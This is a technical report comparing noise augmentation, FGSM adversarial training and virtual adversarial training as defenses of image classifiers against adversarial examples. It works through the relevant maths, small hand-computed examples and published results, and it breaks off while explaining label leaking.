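# Gaussian noise, uniform noise, FGSM examples and virtual adversarial training compared as defenses against adversarial examples

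## Adversarial examples and training on artificial points

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The image classifier GoogLeNet recognized a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after they shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

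A developer can harden a classifier against adversarial examples by training it on artificial points near the real ones. Gaussian noise augmentation makes these points by adding normally distributed noise to each pixel, and uniform noise augmentation by adding noise drawn evenly from an interval. FGSM adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the model's error. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the small change that most alters the model's own prediction.

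Noise is the oldest of these defenses, and neural network researchers were already training on noisy inputs in the 1990s to reduce overfitting. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in neural networks only in 2013, using a numerical search that was too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM, introduced in 2014, was fast enough. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced VAT in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. The FGSM and VAT papers also tried random changes, but only as a control to show how much a well-chosen direction adds. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) compared all four kinds of point in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* and favoured Gaussian noise.

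This report compares the four methods on accuracy, smoothness and the extra computation that the artificial points add to training. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly without attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Smoothness is how gradually the model's confidence changes as an input moves away from a data point.

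### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, have 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 3,072. The classifier is a function from this list to one probability per class. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

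pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

Training aims to reduce a model's loss, which measures its error. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 3.0 when p is 0.05. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how the loss would change with a small increase in each one. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

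An attacker can use the same kind of gradient calculation to make the model do worse, by holding the parameters fixed and differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Its length also measures the model's smoothness. Zantedeschi and colleagues average this length over the test points and report the result as the model's loss sensitivity, with lower values meaning a smoother model.

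### How large is a small change?

Under the usual definition, given in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is less than ε and the model predicts a different label for each. The meaning of ε, the perturbation size, depends on which distance is used. The L∞ norm of a change is its largest single-pixel change. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Some attacks are instead measured by the number of pixels they change, written L0.

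These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order, as a count on a 784-pixel image makes plain:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 |
| Every pixel by 0.075 | 0.075 | 2.1 | 58.8 |

Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. Flipping a single pixel is a larger change in the L∞ norm but about eight times smaller in the L2 norm.

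The ε values in the 2017 comparison by Zantedeschi and colleagues are not directly comparable, because FGSM in its usual form limits the L∞ norm of the change and VAT limits the L2 norm. On MNIST they trained with ε = 0.3 for FGSM and ε = 2.1 for VAT. Although VAT's ε is seven times as large, the FGSM change has an L2 length of 8.4, four times VAT's. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.05 for FGSM, which gives an L2 length of 2.8 over 3,072 values, and kept VAT at 2.1. Their Gaussian noise on MNIST had a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel. Its typical L2 length before clipping is also 8.4, but a single pixel can change by much more than 0.3.

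None of these norms captures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and they use the common ones because earlier work did.

### The attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and commonly crafts adversarial examples on another model, then tries them on the target. This transfer works because models with different architectures, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Zantedeschi and colleagues ran their black-box tests this way, using one network to attack another.

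Six attacks recur in the literature on these defenses.

- FGSM computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
- Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, put a random step before FGSM: each pixel first moves by a small amount α in a random direction, and the gradient step from there uses the remaining ε − α.
- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for the smallest L2 change by treating the classifier as linear around the current point, stepping to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label flips.
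- The saliency-map attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), alters few pixels, picking at each round those with the most influence on the class that the attacker wants.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a long optimization that trades the L2 length of the change against how clearly the logits favour the wrong class.
- PGD (projected gradient descent), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, starts at a random point near the image and takes many small gradient steps, pulling the result back within the allowed perturbation size after each one.

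The attack of Tramèr and colleagues includes a random step to escape gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop pointing to its adversarial examples although the examples still exist. A model with masked gradients resists FGSM but remains easy to fool by other means.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner point out that a successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a failed one may only have been too weak. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. Zantedeschi and colleagues did not run the PGD attack.

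### One template, four choices of change

All four defenses add a change Δx to a training image x with label y, clip the pixels to the valid range where necessary, and train on the result with the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The rule is sound only while the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. MNIST digits stay legible under fairly large changes because nearly all their pixels are either ink or no ink, and people read them without difficulty at ε = 0.25.

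In most versions the clean image stays in the training set too. With J for the loss, Goodfellow and colleagues minimize

α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + Δx, y)

and set α to 0.5, a first guess that worked well enough for them to leave it alone. Mądry and colleagues drop the clean term and train on the changed images only. For Gaussian noise, Zantedeschi and colleagues generated ten noisy copies of each original.

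VAT's one departure from the recipe is that Miyato and colleagues keep the ordinary loss on the clean image and add a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions at x and x + Δx. The model's own output takes the place of the label, so the method also works on unlabelled images. The changed image does not have to be misclassified. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for attacks and defenses, describes virtual adversarial points as intended for training, not for causing misclassification.

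What remains is the choice of Δx.

| Method | How it chooses the change | What it needs to know | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise augmentation | Random normal draw for each pixel | Nothing | None; the standard deviation σ sets the typical size |
| Uniform noise augmentation | Random even draw for each pixel | Nothing | L∞ |
| FGSM adversarial training | Sign of the loss gradient at each pixel | The current model and the label | L∞ |
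| VAT | Direction in which the prediction is most sensitive | The current model | L2 |

Behind the table lies a disagreement about what to minimize. Training on random noise lowers the average loss in the neighbourhood of x. Mądry and colleagues write down the stricter aim, which is to choose the parameters θ so as to minimize the expected value of

max J(x + δ, y), taken over all permitted changes δ

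so that training always works on the worst point in the neighbourhood. FGSM is a one-step attempt at finding that worst point. VAT looks for a worst point as well, but judges it by how far the prediction moves.

The argument for training on the worst point near an image is that random draws hardly ever produce an adversarial example. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Szegedy's group had already observed that sampling at random around an image is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, because they are sparse in a high-dimensional space. Zantedeschi and colleagues argue for noise instead, because a gradient-based method usually strengthens the model in only one direction per image, while noise covers many directions with little computation. Which consideration matters more has to be tested, and the answer may depend on the attack.

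### A model small enough to work by hand

For example, a classifier might sort images of 784 pixels into two classes, A and B. It computes one logit, z = w·x + b, where every weight in w is either +0.1 or −0.1. It gives class A the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is what softmax reduces to for two classes. If an image of class A has z = 3, the model classifies it correctly with a confidence of 95% and a loss of 0.049.

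An attacker can lower each pixel with a positive weight by 0.038, about ten of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, and raise each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by less than 0.004, but all 784 together lower it by 3, to 0, where the model gives A and B equal probability. Doubling the shift to 0.077 per pixel lowers the logit to −3, and the model then gives the wrong class a probability of 95%.

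Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average size m, changing each of n pixels by ε can move the logit by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They also trained a model of this kind to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

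The L2 distance from the image to the boundary between the classes is the logit divided by the L2 length of the weights, a formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in DeepFool. The weights have length 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, so the distance is 3 / 2.8, or 1.07. The shift of 0.038 per pixel has exactly this length, so it is the shortest change that reaches the boundary. The smallest change is the same in L2 and L∞ here only because all the weights have equal size. The gradient of the loss at this image has length (1 − 0.953) × 2.8 = 0.13, which is the image's contribution to the model's loss sensitivity.

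The example leaves out two complications. Many MNIST pixels are exactly 0 and cannot go lower, so clipping would remove part of the shift on a real digit. A linear model also has the same weights everywhere, so its gradient always points straight at the boundary and gradient masking cannot arise, but a deep network's gradient may not point at the boundary, and masking can occur. It is also unsettled how far the linear account explains the behaviour of deep networks. In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues listed several rival explanations and considered the question open.

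## Training on Gaussian and uniform noise

All four defenses add a change to each training image, clip the result, keep the label and train on it. Generating random noise requires no gradients, so a developer can prepare the noisy images before training starts. For each training image x, the developer draws N random changes, sampling each pixel's change independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for Gaussian noise, or uniformly from the interval (−ε, ε) for uniform noise. The network then trains on the originals and the N noisy copies of each.

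Zantedeschi and colleagues added ten noisy copies of each image, which expanded MNIST's training set from 60,000 images to 660,000. They set σ to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 so that it would roughly match the largest change a viewer would not notice. An older variant, described in Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), stores no copies. It adds a new random vector to an image each time the network trains on it, so the network almost never sees the same noisy image twice.

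Clipping causes the noise to brighten images with many black pixels. A black pixel has the value 0, so clipping cancels every negative draw and keeps every positive one. With σ = 0.3, a black pixel brightens by 0.12 on average, so the background of a digit becomes brighter as well as rougher. Zantedeschi and colleagues mention clipping for their experiments on toy data but not for those on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

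### The expected loss and its estimate

Zantedeschi and colleagues state the aim as choosing the parameters θ to minimize

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_Δx J(θ, x + Δx, y), with Δx drawn from N(0, σ²)

The outer average runs over the data and the inner one over all possible noise. Nobody can compute the inner average exactly for a deep network, so they replace it with an average over the N copies:

(1/N) · [J(θ, x + Δx₁, y) + … + J(θ, x + Δx_N, y)]

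This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random samples, and it converges to the true average as N grows. Zantedeschi and colleagues also give a bound on its error. If μ is the true average for one image, they put the probability that the estimate misses μ by t or more at no more than

exp(−t²N / 2σ²)

and they attribute the bound to Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality covers averages of quantities that stay within a fixed range. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the inequality does not apply directly. A bound of nearly the same shape does follow from a standard result about functions of Gaussian variables. Suppose the loss changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit of L2 distance. Then the probability is at most

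2 · exp(−t²N / 2L²σ²)

The printed bound therefore assumes L = 1 and omits the factor of 2 that accounts for the estimate being either too high or too low.

Leaving out L can greatly change the result. In the two-class model with 784 weights of ±0.1, the loss never changes faster than the logit, so L is the length of the weight vector, 2.8. With ten copies and σ = 0.3, the upper limit on the chance of an error of 0.5 or more is below one in a million under the printed formula and 34% under the corrected one. Both limits are for a single image, and errors on different images partly cancel in the training loss.

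Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, also treat noise augmentation as a sampled estimate of an expected loss. They argue that high-dimensional inputs need a very large number of copies, because a few samples cannot capture the noise. This is consistent with the bound, which does not depend on the number of pixels but assumes that the model was fixed before the noise was drawn. Training picks the parameters after the draws, and a large network can learn to do well on ten points around an image without doing well in the rest of the neighbourhood. Ten copies span at most ten of the 784 dimensions. Drawing fresh noise on every pass, as Bishop describes, largely removes this problem.

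### What noise adds to the loss

A Taylor expansion shows what the average over the noise does. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The next step is to average over the noise. The term g·δ vanishes, because each pixel is as likely to go up as down. In the last term, the products of two different pixels' changes also average to zero, because the draws are independent. Each pixel's squared change averages σ², so what remains is

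average of J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ½σ² · trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, give this derivation and point out that normal and uniform noise both meet its assumptions. Clipped noise does not, because its average is no longer zero.

The trace equals the sum of the curvatures along any full set of perpendicular directions. Noise training therefore penalizes curvature equally in every direction and does not single out the one an attacker would use. The term g·δ, which an attacker makes as large as possible, averages to zero.

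In the two-class model, the trace is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the weights, where p is the probability of the correct class. For the image with a logit of 3, the trace is 0.045 × 7.84 = 0.35. Noise with σ = 0.3 should then raise the loss by ½ × 0.09 × 0.35 = 0.016, from 0.049 to about 0.065. This is close to the exact average of 0.066, computed by numerical integration. Before clipping, a worst-case change with an L2 length of 8.4, which is typical of the noise, would lower the logit by 23.5 and raise the loss to more than 20.

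### Noise as a smoothness penalty

Bishop connected noise training to an older technique, Tikhonov regularization, which *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) defines as adding to the loss a penalty that encodes some notion of how smooth the function is. In Bishop's main case, the loss is the squared error between the network's output and a target value, and the trace then splits into two terms. The first is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each pixel, which penalizes steepness. The second multiplies the output's curvature by its error. Since the error can be positive or negative, this term could either penalize or reward curvature.

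Bishop showed that the second term, the curvature term, drops out at the minimum. A flexible enough network, trained on enough data, learns to output the average target for each input, up to a correction of order σ². Its error therefore averages to roughly zero, and so does the curvature term. This leaves only the penalty on squared slopes, which is a Tikhonov penalty.

The result holds only if the noise is small enough for the higher terms of the Taylor expansion to be negligible, and Bishop works in the limit of large data sets. The two training losses are equivalent only at the minimum, so they lead to the same network but differ elsewhere. For linear regression, the noise does not have to be small, because the expansion stops at the second order. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) explains that adding noise to the inputs of a linear regression is exactly the same as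 ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights.

Most image classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. Bishop found that noise still penalizes squared slopes under this loss, but each is divided by y(1 − y), where y is the output probability. He notes that this is not the standard Tikhonov form. In the two-class model, his formula reduces to the p(1 − p) · ‖w‖² computed above, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For given weights, this penalty is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

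A low noise penalty does not by itself mean that the boundary between the classes is far away. Suppose training doubles all the weights and the bias of the two-class model. The logit rises from 3 to 6, and the noise penalty falls from 0.35 to 0.08 (leaving out the factor ½σ²), because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than the squared weights grow. The boundary does not move, so an attacker still needs a change of length 1.07. A real training set limits this effect, since images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it add more to the training loss as the weights grow.

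Rifai and colleagues tested how closely noise and an explicit penalty agree in practice. They trained networks on MNIST, on a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels, and on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Their best results came from Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The test errors, on clean images, were:

| Training | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
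| Penalty on the weights | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Penalty on the slopes | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and slope penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the slope penalty give almost the same error on all three sets, as Bishop's result suggests. Combining them lowers the error further. Rifai and colleagues attribute this to extra control over curvature, since a penalty on slopes alone guarantees flatness only immediately around each training point.

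It is less clear how well the theory carries over to the networks of 2017. Bishop and Rifai et al. assume a smooth function, but Zantedeschi et al. used ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. The network's logits are therefore linear within each of many small regions and bend only at the borders between them. The logits' second derivatives are zero inside a region, so an expansion around x doesn't account for the bends at the borders, which noise with σ = 0.3 may well cross. Averaging over the noise still smooths the loss, but ½σ² · trace(H) may not accurately estimate by how much.

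### Does the shape of the noise matter?

Uniform noise on (−ε, ε) has variance ε²/3, so to second order it has the same effect on the loss as Gaussian noise with σ = ε/√3. For σ = 0.3, the matching interval is (−0.52, 0.52). Any remaining difference between the two effects has to come from higher moments, such as the average fourth power of a pixel's change. In the table below, all rows except the last describe the noise before clipping.

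| | Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | Uniform, ε = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per pixel | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Largest change to one pixel | No limit | 0.52 |
| Average fourth power of a pixel's change | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Typical L2 length over 784 pixels | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation of the logit shift in the two-class model | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average brightening of a black pixel after clipping | 0.12 | 0.13 |

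The fourth powers differ by a factor of 1.67, but this has little effect on a classifier with many inputs. The shift in the logit is the sum of 784 independent terms, each a weight times a pixel's change. Because the terms are many and small, the central limit theorem makes their sum close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of each term, so the logit shifts in nearly the same way under either kind of noise. For the image with a logit of 3, the average loss is about 0.066 in both columns of the table, and the two values differ by only about 0.000001.

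The amount of noise matters much more than its shape. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. Uniform noise on (−0.1, 0.1) gives it a standard deviation of only 0.16 and adds a penalty a third as large. Neither comes close to changing the label, since a logit of 3 lies more than ten standard deviations from the boundary under the Gaussian noise and more than eighteen under the uniform noise. In 95% of Gaussian draws the model's confidence stays between about 92% and 97%.

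The argument depends on having many pixels that each contribute a little. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, give the opposite extreme, a linear classifier that uses a single pixel. The problem is then one-dimensional, so the shape of the noise matters. Uniform noise narrower than the distance to the boundary can never push an input across it, but Gaussian noise occasionally will.

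Zantedeschi and colleagues nevertheless argue that only Gaussian noise smooths the model's confidence. They compared Gaussian and uniform noise on toy data with two inputs, where the central limit theorem does little to make their effects similar. They do not state the width of the uniform interval, so a difference in their plots could come from the amount of noise as easily as from the shape of its distribution.

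They also say that their objective weights changes by their magnitude. The normal distribution does favour small changes to any one pixel, but it almost never produces a small change to the whole image. The squared changes of 784 pixels add up to nearly the same total each time, so Gaussian noise vectors with σ = 0.3 have lengths of 8.4, give or take 0.2. The noisy copies therefore form a thin shell around the image. Matched uniform noise produces a shell at the same distance.

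### How far noise has to go to reach the boundary

The two-class model also shows why random noise makes a poor attack. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in the worst direction, the logit falls by 7.84. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has the same L2 length, 2.8, but typically moves the logit by only 0.28. The ratio is 28, the square root of the number of pixels, because all 784 contributions add up in the worst case but mostly cancel under random noise.

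*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) generalizes this. In n dimensions, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is on the order of √n times the shortest distance. The paper proves this for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose boundary between two classes is nearly flat. In the two-class model, the shortest distance is 1.07, so the distance along a random direction is about 30. The longest possible distance between two valid images, from all black to all white, is only 28, so an image moved along a typical random direction leaves the valid pixel range before its label changes.

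Fawzi and colleagues also studied the range between the two extremes, where an attacker may combine m randomly chosen directions in the best possible way but use no others. The change needed to fool the network is about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest adversarial change, so an attacker with m at one hundredth of n needs only about ten times the worst-case length. They checked this with 1,000 images per network on four networks, one each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At this m, the measured distances exceeded the prediction by 4% to 10% on average, which suggests that the boundaries of these networks are fairly flat near the data.

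These experiments went down to subspaces of n/100 dimensions. Franceschi and colleagues showed that for fully random noise and typical weights, the factor √n holds for both Gaussian noise and uniform noise within a fixed interval. They measured how strong uniform noise had to be before 1.5% of draws changed the label, using a linear classifier on MNIST and VGG-19 on ImageNet. Their formula predicted this threshold closely in both cases. They also found that most ImageNet images keep their label at a colour depth of only 3 bits, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise.

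For noise as a defense, the geometry limits what the copies can teach. In a linear classifier, noise shifts the logit by a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, so it reaches a boundary only if that boundary lies within a few multiples of σ. A classifier that gets 97.7% of the noisy copies of an image right needs a distance to the boundary of just 2σ. At σ = 0.3 that is an L2 distance of 0.6, although the noise itself has length 8.4. If all weights have equal size, an attacker can cover a distance of 0.6 by changing each pixel by 0.021, about five steps of an 8-bit image. Training may well push the boundary further out than this minimum, and a deep network may behave differently. But correct answers on noise of 0.3 per pixel do not imply resistance to an attack of 0.3 per pixel. (Randomized smoothing, a later method, uses the link between σ and distance to give guarantees.)

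Zantedeschi and colleagues accept that random noise does not produce successful attacks, but still call it highly effective for training. Both claims can be true because training on noisy copies penalizes steep slopes in the model, and a flatter model is harder to attack in any direction. This penalty is a better explanation for any protection than the one they put first, that noise explores many directions around each image.

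### Resistance to corruption and resistance to attack

Many experiments on noise training measure whether a network tolerates noisy images, not whether it resists an attacker. Alfadly and colleagues defined robustness as the probability that a prediction stays the same after Gaussian noise is added, averaged over noise levels from 0 to 0.5. They ran 60 augmentation experiments with LeNet, a small network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 2 to 21 noisy copies per image and noise with a standard deviation (σ) from 0.125 to 1.

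Stronger training noise consistently made the networks more tolerant of noise and less accurate on clean images. Clean accuracy rose above that of ordinary training only on MNIST, with 21 copies and a small σ. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, a larger network, augmentation could not improve noise tolerance without a drastic loss of clean accuracy. Alfadly and colleagues attribute the loss to requiring a network to give the same answer for an image and a heavily corrupted version of it. They were promoting an alternative, a formula that approximates the network's average output under noise without any copies, and it performed better in their comparison.

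A more recent study finds a milder trade-off. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the training images with one of three corruptions:

- Gaussian noise with σ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns 5%, 10% or 20% of the pixels fully dark or fully bright
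- Gaussian blur at three strengths

Each setting was repeated ten times. The network trained only on clean images reached about 93% accuracy on clean test images. Its accuracy fell to about 25% under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise and about 20% under the strongest blur.

Corrupting a small share of the training images restored most of the lost accuracy. When 10% to 20% were corrupted, accuracy rose to about 91% under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise and above 80% under the strongest blur. For Gaussian noise, corrupting 5% was enough for a substantial gain. On clean images, training with salt-and-pepper noise lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, from about 92% to 91%, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 left it fairly stable. Gaussian noise with σ of 0.3 or 0.5 began to reduce it, especially when most of the training images were noisy. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues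 judged σ of 0.1 or 0.3 the best balance.

The gains level off when around 10% of the training images are corrupted, whereas adding ten noisy copies per original makes 91% of the training set noisy. The method of Zantedeschi and colleagues may therefore use far more copies than it needs for tolerance of corruption, which adds considerable computation. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did not test attacks, so it is unknown whether the same holds for them. They also tested each network only on the corruption it had trained on, at the same strength, so their results do not show whether training on one kind of noise protects against another.

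The noise in such tests is also much larger than a typical adversarial change. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28 before clipping, ten times that of an FGSM change with ε = 0.05. An attacker who chooses the direction can reach the decision boundary with a far smaller change, but noise this large can reach it even in a random direction, which is why an ordinary network fails on it and training on it helps.

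## Training on fast gradient sign examples

FGSM chooses the change to the image, δ, that makes the term g·δ in the expansion of the loss as large as possible, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Averaging over random noise cancels this term. Goodfellow and colleagues derive FGSM by keeping only g·δ from the expansion, which treats the loss as linear around the image.

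Under an L∞ limit, no pixel may change by more than ε, and each pixel adds its own product gᵢδᵢ to g·δ. The total is largest when every pixel moves the full distance ε in its own uphill direction:

Δx = ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign step moves a pixel with a small slope as far as a pixel with a steep one. It raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel.

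Under an L2 limit, the best change is parallel to the gradient, scaled to length ε:

Δx = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The linearized loss then rises by ε‖g‖₂. Zantedeschi and colleagues used this version in their experiments on toy data.

FGSM and a step of the same L2 length along the gradient differ most when a few pixels affect the loss much more than the rest. Suppose the slope of the loss is 0.1 for 100 of an image's 784 pixels and 0.01 for the other 684. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes the image by an L2 length of 2.8 and raises the linearized loss by 1.7. The step along the gradient raises it by 2.9, but it changes each of the 100 important pixels by 0.27, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.1.

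An ε chosen for the sign version is meaningless for the L2 version. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried several kinds of single-step training on ImageNet, with ε up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Training with the L2 version left only 22.5% accuracy under a single-step attack with ε = 16. Read literally, their formula limits the L2 length of the whole change to 16 pixel levels, which is about 0.03 levels for each of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image. The poor result is probably due more to the size of the change than to its direction.

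For each batch of images, the developer computes the pixel gradient, builds the FGSM examples and updates the parameters to reduce the mixed loss, which weighs the clean images and the FGSM examples equally. Unlike noisy images, FGSM examples cannot be prepared in advance, because the gradient depends on the current parameters. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so the update treats each example as fixed and does not account for how the next FGSM step will change with the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother changes that avoid this problem, such as adding a scaled gradient, but these regularized the network less.

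### The L1 norm inside the loss

For a linear classifier, the effect of FGSM training has an exact formula. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the model is right. Moving every pixel by ε against the correct class lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on the FGSM example is

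log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

FGSM finds the true worst point here, because the logit really is linear. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y also multiplying ε‖w‖₁, which gives that term the wrong sign when y = −1.)

In the two-class model with 784 weights of ±0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 78.4. With ε = 0.1, the FGSM step therefore lowers the logit by 7.84, from 3 to −4.84. This change is 28 times the typical shift from Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm. The model then predicts the wrong class with 99.2% confidence, and the loss rises from 0.049 to 4.85.

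L1 weight decay also uses ‖w‖₁ but adds a multiple of it to the loss as a separate term, so its pull on the weights stays the same whatever the margin. In FGSM training, the pull weakens once the margin is comfortably larger than ε‖w‖₁. It is at 99% of full strength for the image with a margin of 3, and would be at 1.5% if the same weights gave a margin of 12. The pull stays strong for a model that cannot reach such margins, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that FGSM training makes underfitting worse.

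On MNIST, FGSM training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error.

The formula also shows how FGSM training differs from noise training. Doubling the weights and bias of the two-class model lowers the noise penalty without moving the boundary, but it raises the FGSM loss from 4.85 to 9.68 because a perturbation of size ε can push the image across the boundary. To lower this loss, the model has to move the boundary away from the image rather than become more confident.

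### The MNIST experiment and its noise controls

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM training on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions of their inputs. They attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.25. As controls, they trained maxout networks on two kinds of random noise.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
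| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Random +ε or −ε at each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise on (−ε, ε) | 90.4% | 97.8% |

The ±ε control isolates the effect of direction. Like FGSM, it changes every pixel by exactly 0.25, so the change has the same L2 length of 7, but the signs are random. Training on it barely helps the network.

FGSM training also slightly reduced the original network's test error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the layers from 240 to 1,600 units. Without FGSM training, the larger network overfit and had an error of 1.14%. With FGSM training, and using the error on adversarial validation images to choose when to stop, they got an average error of 0.782% over five runs. They don't report the noise controls' error on clean images.

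Goodfellow and colleagues describe FGSM training as a search for the hard examples among all the noisy ones. They attribute the failure of noise to the fact that g·δ, the dot product of the gradient and the noise, averages to zero when the noise has zero mean. Many noisy copies are therefore no harder to classify than the original image, and some are easier.

Noise still penalizes curvature, but on MNIST that penalty gave no useful protection against FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found the same on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier. Under FGSM with ε = 16, accuracy was 36.7% after ordinary training, 32.7% after training with random-sign noise and 31.8% with normally distributed noise.

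Both experiments favour FGSM training in one respect, because they used the same attack for training and testing. In the transfer results of Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM examples made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% error on the FGSM-trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made on the FGSM-trained network itself. This hints at a problem, because an attacker with full knowledge of a model should do better than one without it.

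### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM examples with ε = 8.

A network trained on FGSM examples can classify them more accurately than clean images, an effect that "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to recognize this change and infer the label from it. An attacker who does not know the true label cannot produce a change that reveals it, so the extra accuracy does not protect against that attacker.

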